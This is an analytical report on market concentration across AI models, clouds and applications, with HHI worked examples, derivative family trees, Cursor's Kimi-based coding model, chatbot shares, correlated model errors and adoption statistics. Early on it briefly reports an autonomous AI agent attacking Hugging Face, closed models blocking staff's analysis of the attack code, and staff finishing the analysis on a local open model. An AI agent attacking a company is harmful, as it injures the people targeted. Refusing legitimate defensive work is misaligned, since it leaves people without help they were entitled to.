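Suppose an insurer fine-tunes an open-weight model to sort claims letters. It picks the training examples, so it decides what counts as a suspicious claim. The letters never leave its servers, and it can run the model on any suitable chips and upgrade when it likes. The base model's developer can't raise the price or withdraw the model. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but the customer never holds the resulting weights, so the developer can still raise the price or withdraw the model.

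Nearly everything else comes from the base model, including its grasp of language, the length of text it can handle, and any errors or security weaknesses that the insurer's training doesn't remove. Fine-tuning on 50,000 letters teaches the model what the insurer wants, but not much new medicine or law. The insurer also has no say in the next version of the base model. When a better base model appears, the insurer can reuse its letters but generally not its trained weights, because those fit only the old model. If the developer stops publishing new models, the insurer's model keeps working but falls behind.

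Holding the weights gives developers some of this control, even without fine-tuning. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of a Hugging Face report, says that after an autonomous AI agent attacked the company, staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff finished the analysis with a compressed copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

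### Who gets the credit?

Suppose ten developers get equal numbers of downloads. Eight of them adapted the same base model, and the other two built their models independently. Crediting each developer with its own model's downloads gives an HHI of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. Crediting the base model's developer with the downloads of all eight adapted models gives it an 80 per cent share and raises HHI to 0.8² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.66.

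An analyst could also split the credit. If the base developer gets a fraction c of each derivative's downloads and the maker gets the rest,

HHI = (0.8c)² + 8 × (0.1 × (1 − c))² + 2 × 0.1²

| Base developer's share of the credit | HHI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A quarter | 0.105 |
| Half | 0.20 |
| All | 0.66 |

The same ten models can therefore look like a market with ten equal rivals or a market with one dominant supplier. Longpre and colleagues call the second approach "Recursive Model Attribution" because it passes credit up the chain to the base model. If a firm fine-tunes Llama and a hobbyist compresses the result, a download of the hobbyist's copy counts toward Meta's total.

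They used this rule when they found that downloads had spread to smaller developers after 2022, so the spread didn't come simply from counting every adapter of a Google or Meta model as independent. But their records of which model came from which cover only the most popular models, so the rule may miss the origins of many smaller derivatives. That would make the market look more dispersed than it is.

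Whether to credit makers or base developers depends on the question. Crediting makers is better for finding out who decides how a model handles a customer's request. Crediting base developers is better for estimating how many models a flaw in Qwen could affect, or how many teams would need a new supplier if Alibaba stopped publishing models.

### Three leaders in just over two years

*The ATOM Report* tracks which base models developers choose to build new derivatives on each month. Mistral, a French company, accounted for 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and fell to 11 per cent by February 2026. Qwen's rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026.

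The February shares of Qwen and Meta alone give an HHI of 0.49. If no other developer had a larger share than Meta, the HHI for all developers was at most 0.51, about the same as for two equal suppliers.

That month may have been unusual, because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 40 per cent or more from May 2025 to March 2026, and Meta's and Google's at about 10 per cent each. If Qwen had exactly 40 per cent and no other developer had more than 10, HHI would be only 0.18 to 0.22. It is also unclear when Qwen took the lead. The report gives June 2024 but attributes most of that month's spike to spam, and Meta reached its peak two months later.

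These figures cover only derivatives of the language models that the report tracks. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that someone has only converted to run on a home computer. Broader counts also put Qwen first but differ on how many derivatives it has. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, and its ratios imply about 58,000 for Meta. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

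Rai describes how a popular model family can reinforce its lead as developers adopt it and build derivatives, which attract new users. Hugging Face counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, which fits this account because demand stayed steady between launches. But Meta could have benefited from the same cycle in 2024, and it lost three-quarters of its share in 18 months. Developers whose existing models were derivatives of Llama could still start their next project with Qwen.

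A count of derivatives also gives a hobbyist's experiment with six downloads the same weight as a commercial product with a million users. In the ATOM data, only about 1 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on models from Chinese developers other than Alibaba. Yet one of those developers, Moonshot, supplied the base for a leading American coding model.

### Broad, shallow family trees

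*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the links between base models and their derivatives among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example is the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 147 members. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct derivatives, 5 fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, but the family still reaches a fifth generation.

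Most trees are broad and shallow, although a few are nearly 40 generations deep. Of the study's 191,072 fine-tuning links, 40,922 had a parent that was itself fine-tuned, so about 79 per cent of fine-tuned models came straight from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent. Most makers go back to the original developer's release instead of building on each other's work, so one maker's improvements don't usually reach the others.

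By the same counts, two fine-tuned models picked at random share an immediate parent about 0.66 per cent of the time, so the HHI by parent model is about 0.007, equivalent to around 150 equally popular parents. This HHI is far below the ATOM figure for developers. One reason is that Laufer and colleagues treat each size of Qwen as a separate base model, and Alibaba has published more than 460 open models. Their data also include image and speech models and end in 2025. A developer who wants to fine-tune a model has many to choose from, but one company may have made many of them.

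Laufer and colleagues also compared the licences of parents and derivatives and found that they differed in 15 per cent of cases, with the derivative's licence tending to be more permissive. For example, derivatives of Google's Gemma often carry licences that omit Gemma's restrictions on use, which may breach the original terms. A company that adapts one of these derivatives could therefore have less legal freedom than the derivative's licence suggests.

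Derivatives of the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which suggests that makers tend to change models in similar ways. Many derivatives list only English, even when the base model lists several languages. But these comparisons use model descriptions, which software often fills in automatically, and a model may handle languages its maker didn't list.

Only about one in ten of the 1.86 million models had a record of the model it was fine-tuned from. Some of the rest are original or belong to other categories, such as compressed copies, but many developers may not have recorded their model's origin.

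### The companies and volunteers who repackage models

Many people who publish derivatives only compress an existing model, without training it further. They store each parameter with fewer bits, a process called quantization. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 15 at 4 bits, small enough for a powerful home computer. The smaller copy does much the same work but is usually somewhat less accurate.

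Three repackagers (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) together had more than 22 per cent of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Among popular models, quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8 per cent in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025. Base developers leave most repackaging to others. According to The AI Wire, Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF copies of its models. GGUF is a format for running models locally.

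Repackagers have some influence, because many people can run only the models that someone has converted for their computer. But conversion takes few resources and anyone with the weights can do it, so a repackager that neglected a popular model would be much easier to replace than the developer that trained it.

Crediting repackaged models to their original developers can raise or lower HHI. In the final year of Longpre and colleagues' data, lmstudio-community had 16.4 per cent of downloads, which added 0.027 to HHI. If all of those downloads were of Qwen copies, crediting them to Alibaba would raise HHI by about 0.015. If they were evenly divided among 20 developers' models, crediting those developers would lower it by about 0.02.

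### One company's gains from adapting a model

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without disclosing that the model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that a co-founder called the omission "a miss" after Kimi employees investigated the model. Composer 2 wouldn't appear in a count of derivatives on Hugging Face, because customers can use it only through Cursor. In data on paid use, it could look like the work of an independent developer.

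Cursor did much more than light fine-tuning. For Composer 2.5, released in May, it again started from Kimi K2.5's weights and trained them further on a large collection of code. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, in a simulation of its coding tool. The model ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents and second on cost per task.

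These rankings show that a company can build a competitive product on someone else's base model, but they don't show how much the extra training helped. Measuring the gain would require testing Kimi K2.5 in the same coding tool. A customer quoted on Cursor's product page says that Composer 2.5 scores higher than open-weight models, but Cursor chose the quotation.

The extra training also needed a lot of computing power. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that a Cursor executive told users about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor therefore used about three times as much as the base model had needed. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share for Composer 2.5 at 85 per cent, nearly six times the base model's share.

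Computing power is a poor measure of dependence. Cursor might have used three times as much as Moonshot and still been unable to build Composer at that time without a strong model to start from. Yet if credit were divided by computing power, Moonshot would get a quarter or less, and HHI in the ten-developer example would stay close to 0.10.

Cursor also relied on a host. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' training and inference platform under an authorised commercial partnership.

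Cursor has since tried to replace Moonshot's model. It is training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing power, and says the project has the equivalent of a million H100 chips at the Colossus 2 data centre. Cursor's product page is now headed "Cursor is now Grok Build", after SpaceXAI's Grok models. Cursor may no longer need another developer's base model, but it would instead depend on SpaceXAI, one of the few companies with enough chips to train one.

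### Light fine-tuning and its use

Most fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training. The computing power needed to train a model rises roughly in proportion to its size multiplied by the number of training tokens. If a developer pre-trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and a customer fine-tunes all of its parameters on 15 million, the customer needs about a millionth as much computing power. Preparing good examples and testing the result may cost more than the computing power.

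Whether fine-tuning saves money depends on how much the customer uses the model. Suppose an insurer spends $9,000 preparing and testing a small model that costs $0.20 per thousand letters, replacing a closed model that costs $2. It saves $1.80 per thousand letters and breaks even after 5 million. If it switches to a new base model every year, it has to spend part of the $9,000 again each time. Fine-tuning only to save money therefore suits large, repetitive jobs, though a company may also do it for privacy or better results.

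Hugging Face says that fine-tuning often quickly narrows the gap between small models and the leading ones, but it gives no figures for particular tasks, and it benefits when people adapt models on its site. It also reports that more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts in March 2026, but an account might belong to a team that runs a fine-tuned model for millions of customers or to researchers who have only downloaded one.

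Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day for customised models is better evidence of actual use. Lambert reports that, according to the company, this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer. But Fireworks sells the service, and it reported the number of tokens rather than customers. A few heavy users like Cursor could account for much of the total, so the figure shows that customised models are heavily used but doesn't show that many firms depend on them.

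### Local control and shared supply

Fine-tuning has given many people and companies control over how a model behaves and where it runs. The developer of the base model can't take this control away once it has published the weights under suitable terms. This makes a hospital worried about patient records, or a firm worried about a sudden price rise, more independent, even if every other hospital and firm also uses Qwen.

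Fine-tuning a model doesn't give a developer the means to pre-train the next one, so developers who only fine-tune still depend on others for new base models. The AI Wire reports that most American open-weight releases with more than 100 billion parameters in 2026 built on Chinese models. If Alibaba and the other Chinese developers stopped publishing models, American firms could keep their current derivatives, but they would have fewer sources of better base models.

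Developers would still have some choice of base model. They moved from Mistral to Meta and then to Qwen in just over two years, and Google, OpenAI and Meta have all published newer open-weight models. Developers can therefore stop relying on any one supplier more easily than they can stop relying on the small group that can afford to train such models and is willing to give them away.

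## Are AI applications more dispersed than the models and clouds beneath them?

A company can launch an AI application without training a model or owning a chip, so the application layer should be easier to enter than the layers beneath it. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe the layer as thriving but warn that each narrow market could end up with one dominant company. Concentration figures that pool all applications would not show this. A hospital that needs transcription can't use a legal research tool instead, so HHI for transcription tools reflects its choices better than HHI for all applications.

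### General chatbots

The best data are on general chatbots, but ChatGPT's share ranges from less than half to 95 per cent, depending on what the analyst counts. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, reports shares of website visits, as estimated by Similarweb. Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) gives shares of active users from the app tracker Sensor Tower. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) counts web visits and app sessions together across six chatbots. Loupia (2026), in *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*, reports each chatbot's share of the traffic that chatbots send to other websites.

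| Measure (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, October | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 0.38–0.39 |
| Active app users, May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 0.30–0.31 |
| Web visits plus app sessions, September | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | 0.66–0.68 |
| Visitors sent to other websites, August | 95% | Under 3% | Not given | Above 0.90 |

(Localogy puts the combined share of all other apps below 5 per cent, but the three leaders' shares add up to only 84.4 per cent. 林's version, in which each of the others has less than 5 per cent, is the one that adds up.)

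Frequent use of ChatGPT could explain much of the difference between the second and third rows, because a count of monthly users includes each person once, however often they return, while a count of visits or sessions rises with repeat use. A website visit ends after 30 minutes without activity or at midnight, according to Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*. An app session is a period in which someone has the app open. If 100 people open chatbot A four times a day and 80 other people open chatbot B twice a month, then over 30 days A has 56 per cent of the users but 99 per cent of the sessions.

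The 81 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the six services don't include Meta AI or Microsoft's Copilot. Adding app sessions to website visits also mixes two counting rules. Someone who opens an app three times in 20 minutes may count as three sessions, while the same behaviour on a website counts as one visit. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results and AI answers, and it acknowledges a financial interest in showing that AI use is large. Similarweb, which supplied the data for the first and third rows, sells its traffic estimates.

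The minutes people spend in an app measure how much attention it gets. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Meta AI passed Gemini in August to become the second-largest chatbot app in the United States, with 17.7 per cent of daily users to Gemini's 17.2. A month earlier, Apptopia had found that Americans spent about 9.5 minutes a day in Meta AI and about 22 in ChatGPT. If ChatGPT still had the 42 per cent of American daily users that Apptopia gave it in February, it had 2.3 times as many users as Meta AI in July but 5.4 times as many minutes. Minutes are an imperfect measure of use, because a slow answer keeps people in the app longer and an agent can work for an hour while its user is away from the screen.

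It is clearer that chatbot use has become more dispersed than how concentrated it remains. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of website visits at about 76 per cent in June 2025 and 53 per cent in May 2026, which implies that HHI fell from about 0.59 to 0.37. ChatGPT's visits stayed roughly flat while its rivals' grew. HHI then rose slightly by October, as ChatGPT regained some share and Gemini slipped. Graphite's figures also show dispersal, but from a much higher level of concentration. ChatGPT had 89 per cent of sessions at the end of 2025, although that count covered five chatbots instead of six.

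### What default placement hides

Website data leave out phone apps and assistants built into other products, which matters most for Google. In August 2026, Google announced that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users (EconoTimes, *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*, 2026). 林 notes that this total excludes the Gemini features in Gmail and Google Docs, as well as AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search that also has more than a billion monthly users. The totals can't be added because the same person may use more than one of these products.

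On Android phones, people can use Gemini without opening its app. Tech Digest, citing Sensor Tower data from late 2025, reports that twice as many American Android users used Gemini through the operating system as through the app. A count of app users would miss anyone who used only the built-in version.

Office software hides use in a similar way. Daily American users of Microsoft's consumer Copilot app fell 84 per cent between March and July 2026, from 1.1 million to 181,000, and Microsoft then merged the app with its business version. Apptopia's next comparison of consumer apps therefore left Copilot out, although employees could still use it at work. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis on the OECD's AI website, concludes that Copilot's use comes largely from Microsoft's own ecosystem.

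Whether default use should count depends on what is being measured. When people read an unrequested AI summary above their Google search results, that is good evidence of Google's influence over what they see, but poor evidence that they prefer Gemini to ChatGPT.

Website visit counts also exclude use through an API, which brings in about 45 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026).

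### Coding tools and personal agents

Web-traffic data miss much of the use of coding tools, because programmers run many of them in desktop editors and command-line windows. Company announcements give some idea of scale. In November 2025, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code each passed an annual revenue rate of $1 billion, according to their makers. Calculating market shares would also require figures for rivals such as GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, and this market can change a lot in a year.

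In its December 2025 survey, Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54 per cent and OpenAI's at 21 per cent, but it credited usage to the developers of the models rather than the makers of the applications. A programmer using Claude through Cursor would add to Anthropic's share, even though Cursor competes with Anthropic's own coding application, Claude Code.

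Personal agents are too new for reliable market-share figures. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Account numbers may overstate use, because someone can set up an agent and never use it. Even a count of active users would be a crude measure, since one agent may book a family's holidays while another only sets reminders.

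### Tracing applications to their suppliers

Suppose five AI legal assistants each have 20 per cent of their market, so HHI at the application layer is 0.20. Four of them run on one developer's model and the fifth runs on another's. The developers' shares are 80 and 20 per cent, so HHI at the model layer is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The next step is to find where the models run. If the first developer serves half of its requests from cloud X and half from cloud Y, each cloud handles 40 per cent of the market. If the fifth assistant uses an open-weight model hosted on X, that cloud's share rises to 60 per cent, and the HHI at the cloud layer is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

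The same method works when applications divide their requests among several suppliers. If application i has a share sᵢ of the market and sends a fraction aᵢⱼ of its requests to supplier j, that supplier's share is

tⱼ = s₁ × a₁ⱼ + s₂ × a₂ⱼ + … + sₙ × aₙⱼ

and HHI at the supplier's layer is the sum of the squares of these shares. It can be lower than HHI for applications. If one application has the whole market but divides its requests equally between two developers, HHI is 1 for applications and 0.5 for models.

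Open-weight models make it especially important to trace both steps, because the developer of the model often isn't the company that runs it.

| Arrangement of the five assistants | Applications | Models | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four use one closed model on X and Y; one uses an open-weight model on X | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Four use the same open-weight model and one uses another; each runs on a different cloud | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
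| Each uses a different open-weight model; all run on X | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In the second arrangement, a flaw in the shared model could affect four assistants, but no cloud could shut down more than one. In the third, the assistants don't share a model, but an outage at X would stop them all. Their developers could move the models to other clouds, but perhaps not on the day of the outage.

Tracing general chatbots to their underlying models changes measured concentration little, because ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek run mainly on their owners' models. At the cloud layer, the result depends on how OpenAI and Anthropic divide ChatGPT and Claude among clouds, which they don't publish. If all of ChatGPT ran on one cloud and all of Claude ran on Google's, alongside Gemini, those two clouds would account for 55.7 and 35.7 per cent of October's website visits, and HHI would be about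 0.44. If OpenAI instead divided ChatGPT equally between Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic divided Claude equally among Google, Amazon and Microsoft, HHI would be about 0.26.

Chatbots are therefore no more dispersed than the layers beneath them. Their HHI is at least 0.30 on every measure in the earlier table, compared with 0.28 to 0.36 for business spending on models and 0.12 to 0.14 for ownership of AI chips. Gambacorta and Shreeti put the three largest cloud companies' combined share of the global cloud market at nearly three-quarters, which implies an HHI of at least about 0.18, though that market includes ordinary websites and data storage. The familiar picture of many applications built on a few models fits specialised products better, but the data on those products is the weakest.

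### One owner at several layers

Measuring each layer separately also misses companies that operate at more than one. Two industries could each have four equal firms selling cloud computing, four selling models and four selling applications, giving an HHI of 0.25 at every layer. But if the twelve firms are independent in one industry, while the same four firms operate at all three layers in the other, a new application company in the second industry has to buy its model and computing power from its competitors.

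Large technology companies have developed more like the second industry. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) used a language model to read the business descriptions that large American technology companies file each year and sort the companies' activities into the same five layers that Gambacorta and Shreeti use. In the early 2000s, the companies operated at two of the five layers on average. More recently they operated at three or four, and some at all five.

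This count measures breadth, so a small chip business adds as much as a dominant one. It covers ten listed companies, including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private. A company can also be large without being integrated. Some of the twenty largest AI companies, such as the chipmakers TSMC and SK Hynix, supply critical parts but don't necessarily sell cloud services, models or applications.

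Integration can help customers. A company that makes its own chips avoids paying another designer's profit margin and may pass on some of the saving. Frost and colleagues expect integration to improve efficiency and possibly innovation, and they describe competition among the giants as fierce.

A supplier that also competes with its customers has a reason to treat them worse. Suppose a coding tool costs $20 a month, and its maker pays $12 of that to a model developer whose own coding tool also costs $20. If the developer raises its token price so that the maker pays $18, the maker's margin falls from $8 to $2, while the price of the developer's own tool stays the same. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. It works only if the maker has no good alternative supplier; otherwise the developer loses the sale. Market shares at the application layer might not reveal the squeeze until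 the maker left the market.

### Investments and supply contracts

Companies can also be tied together without sharing an owner. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that large technology companies supplied 67 per cent of the money raised by generative AI start-ups in 2023. Frost and colleagues found that, among deals made by AI companies, large American technology companies more recently accounted for nearly 70 per cent of those involving AI models and 33 per cent of those involving applications. The last two figures are shares of the number of deals, so a small stake counts as much as a takeover.

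When the investor and the start-up compete, a stake weakens the investor's incentive to fight for customers, because it gets back part of the profit on any customer it loses to the start-up. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, adjusted HHI for this effect. If a firm with market share a owns a fraction b of the profits of a rival with share c, but has no say in how the rival operates,

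adjusted HHI = HHI + a × b × c

Google has invested in Anthropic. If its stake were 15 per cent, it would increase concentration by 0.242 × 0.15 × 0.115 ≈ 0.004, based on October's shares of website visits. A full merger of Gemini and Claude would add 0.056, or 13 times as much. The stake therefore barely changes competition between the two chatbots, at least on this measure.

The adjusted HHI doesn't cover ties between a cloud company and its customers, which may matter more. In a paper published in March 2025, Gambacorta and Shreeti describe an agreement between Amazon and Anthropic much like the exclusive one between Microsoft and OpenAI. Those terms are now out of date, because both developers have contracts with several suppliers.

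Even without exclusivity, long contracts can leave little computing power for newcomers. Suppose three clouds each have 100 units and have committed 80 of them to the same two developers for five years. HHI for clouds is 0.33 with or without these contracts, but another developer can rent only 60 units instead of 300. If the contracts let the two developers resell what they don't need, newcomers could get more, but they would be buying from the companies they hope to compete with.

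Investments can distort revenue shares too. If a cloud company invests 10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the company's cloud, the company's revenue rises by 10 billion without any money from outside customers. An analyst who measures cloud shares by revenue would see the company's share grow, and could easily mistake the company's own money for outside demand.

### Shared models and correlated failure

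Applications can fail together even if they and the clouds beneath them all have different owners. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two employers can both be worse off using the same hiring algorithm, even though it is more accurate than their own staff.

In a simplified example, two employers each hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate, and chance decides who picks first. A manager recognises the outstanding candidate half the time. An algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time, but when it fails, it fails for both employers.

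| Choice | First employer's chance of hiring the candidate | Second employer's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both rely on their own managers | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 32.5%, or less if their errors overlap |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% |

With separate managers, the candidate misses out only if both managers miss them, so the chance of getting a job is 1 − 0.5² = 75 per cent. With the shared algorithm, the chance is 70 per cent. Yet each employer does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off.

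The result depends on the numbers. If the algorithm recognised the candidate 80 per cent of the time, sharing it would work better than using two separate managers. The advantage of separate managers also shrinks if they make the same mistakes, for instance because they share a prejudice about where good candidates went to university.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the problem by dividing the proportion of people whom every system fails by the proportion expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model in the same way, all five reject one in ten, and the ratio is 10,000. The lenders could have equal market shares in both cases.

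In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made failures fall on the same people more often. Sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how each user adapted it. Four assistants that run on one model may therefore make quite different mistakes if their makers train and instruct it differently, and HHI at the model layer doesn't measure those differences.

Later studies tested systems that were already in use. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems on 11 data sets of text, images and speech. For some people, every available system gave a wrong result. When a system improved, it was mostly on cases that another system already got right, so the number of people failed by every system rarely fell.

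*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four possible answers, models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors with models from other developers. An application firm that adds a model from a second developer gets some protection against outages and price rises, but perhaps much less against mistakes. Applications could therefore still fail in the same ways even if the model layer is dispersed.

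### Competition among applications

ChatGPT's falling share of visits and Claude's growth are both signs that chatbots compete for users. Claude's share of daily American app users rose from 1.3 per cent in December 2025 to 16.6 per cent in July 2026, according to Apptopia, which had suggested in November 2025 that Claude might have lost its chance to become a mass consumer product. The share then slipped to 14.4 per cent in August. Copilot's decline shows that default placement isn't enough to keep people using an app, even when its maker also makes the software on their work computers.

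People who try a rival chatbot often keep using their first one, however. Fortune (2026) reported in February that one in five AI users used several apps. Apptopia (2026) compared how long people spent in their usual chatbot in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one. In all but one of the pairings it studied, they kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5 per cent. People who download a second chatbot may have more work for AI that month, so the comparison can't show what effect the new app had.

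Application companies can also change suppliers without their users noticing. If two of the four legal assistants that share a model each switched to a different new developer, HHI at the model layer would fall from 0.68 to 0.28, with no change in the assistants' shares. But a company may have spent months writing instructions and tests for one model, and it would have to repeat some of that work for the next.

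Training a model is the more expensive way for an application company to stop relying on a model supplier, and it can create a new dependence. If Cursor replaces Moonshot's model with the one it is training with SpaceXAI, it would depend on SpaceXAI at both the model and computing layers.

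## Who uses AI, and how heavily?

Statistics on AI use mix three measures: access, adoption and intensity. Access requires a device, an internet connection, a supplier that operates in the country and a price the person can afford. Adoption means having used AI at least once in a given period. Intensity is how much someone uses it, measured in messages, tokens or money. In a survey covering March, a nurse who asked a chatbot about a drug name once that month and a programmer whose agents processed a hundred million tokens would each count as one adopter.

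The number of users also depends on the period counted. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in less than three years, a figure that includes people who tried a chatbot once and never returned. Microsoft estimates that 16.3 per cent of the world's working-age population used them in the second half of 2025, or under 900 million of the roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64.

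### Workers and firms

In August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily, according to the polling company Gallup. The share of workers who count as AI users therefore ranges from about half to about one in six, depending on how often they must use it to count. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) gives February's figures, from a survey of 23,717 employees, as 50, 28 and 13 per cent. Over those six months, the share using AI daily grew by nearly a quarter, while the share using it at all grew by only 6 per cent.

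The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of businesses said yes between December 2025 and early May 2026. By December 2026 the share was about a quarter overall and above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

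These figures aren't directly comparable with the Bureau's earlier series, because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write job adverts could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so some of the jump between the two series comes from the wording.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. The Census review found that 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with under 20 per cent of firms with four or fewer, according to a summary by Your AI Reference (2026). Adoption among firms with fewer than 20 employees barely changed between December and May.

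The measured rate of AI use depends on whether an analyst counts firms or jobs, because large firms are few but employ many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms had 32 per cent of employment. Suppose 90 firms have 10 employees each and 10 firms have 200 each. If 15 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones use AI, then 19 per cent of firms use it, and they employ 950 of the 2,900 workers, or 33 per cent. This employment share counts everyone at those firms, including cleaners and drivers who never use AI, so it is not the share of workers who use it.

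Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work. Some employees probably use a personal account without their employer knowing, and whoever answers the survey for a large business may not know what every department does.

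### Countries

Microsoft tracks AI adoption in 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft's report for the second quarter of 2026 puts adoption at 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age population, up from 17.8 per cent in the first quarter. Adoption was 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 per cent in Singapore and 13.4 per cent in Thailand, according to a Thai news report by RYT9 (2026). The United States ranked 21st at 33.0 per cent, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

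Microsoft says the gap in AI adoption between the richer Global North and the Global South is widening. *17.8% of the world used AI in Q1 2026* reports first-quarter adoption of 27.5 per cent in the North and 15.4 per cent in the South. In the second quarter, the rates were 28.8 and 16.2 per cent, so the gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. But the ratio stayed at about 1.8, because adoption in the South grew slightly faster relative to its lower starting rate. The figures imply that about two-thirds of AI users live in the South, which has far more people.

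Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised records from its own platforms, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. This works less well where few people use Microsoft's products. Countries with too little data, including much of Sub-Saharan Africa, get their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The data therefore can't show how those countries differ or whether one is catching up with its neighbours. A companion page, Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), adds that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the measure leaves out AI built into other software.

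The world total may be too low. An adoption rate of 18.8 per cent implies about a billion users of all AI tools, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) claims more than a billion people for ChatGPT alone. Some of these users are outside the working-age range or have more than one account, but probably too few to offset the people who use only Gemini, DeepSeek or another rival. Both figures come from companies that sell AI and benefit from reporting high use.

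### Use per head, from one company's records

Anthropic publishes an index that adjusts each country's use of Claude for population:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) gives Denmark an index of 2.1. In Anthropic's first country figures, from 2025, Singapore's index was 4.6, India's 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. The index is relative, so it would not change if everyone in the world doubled their use.

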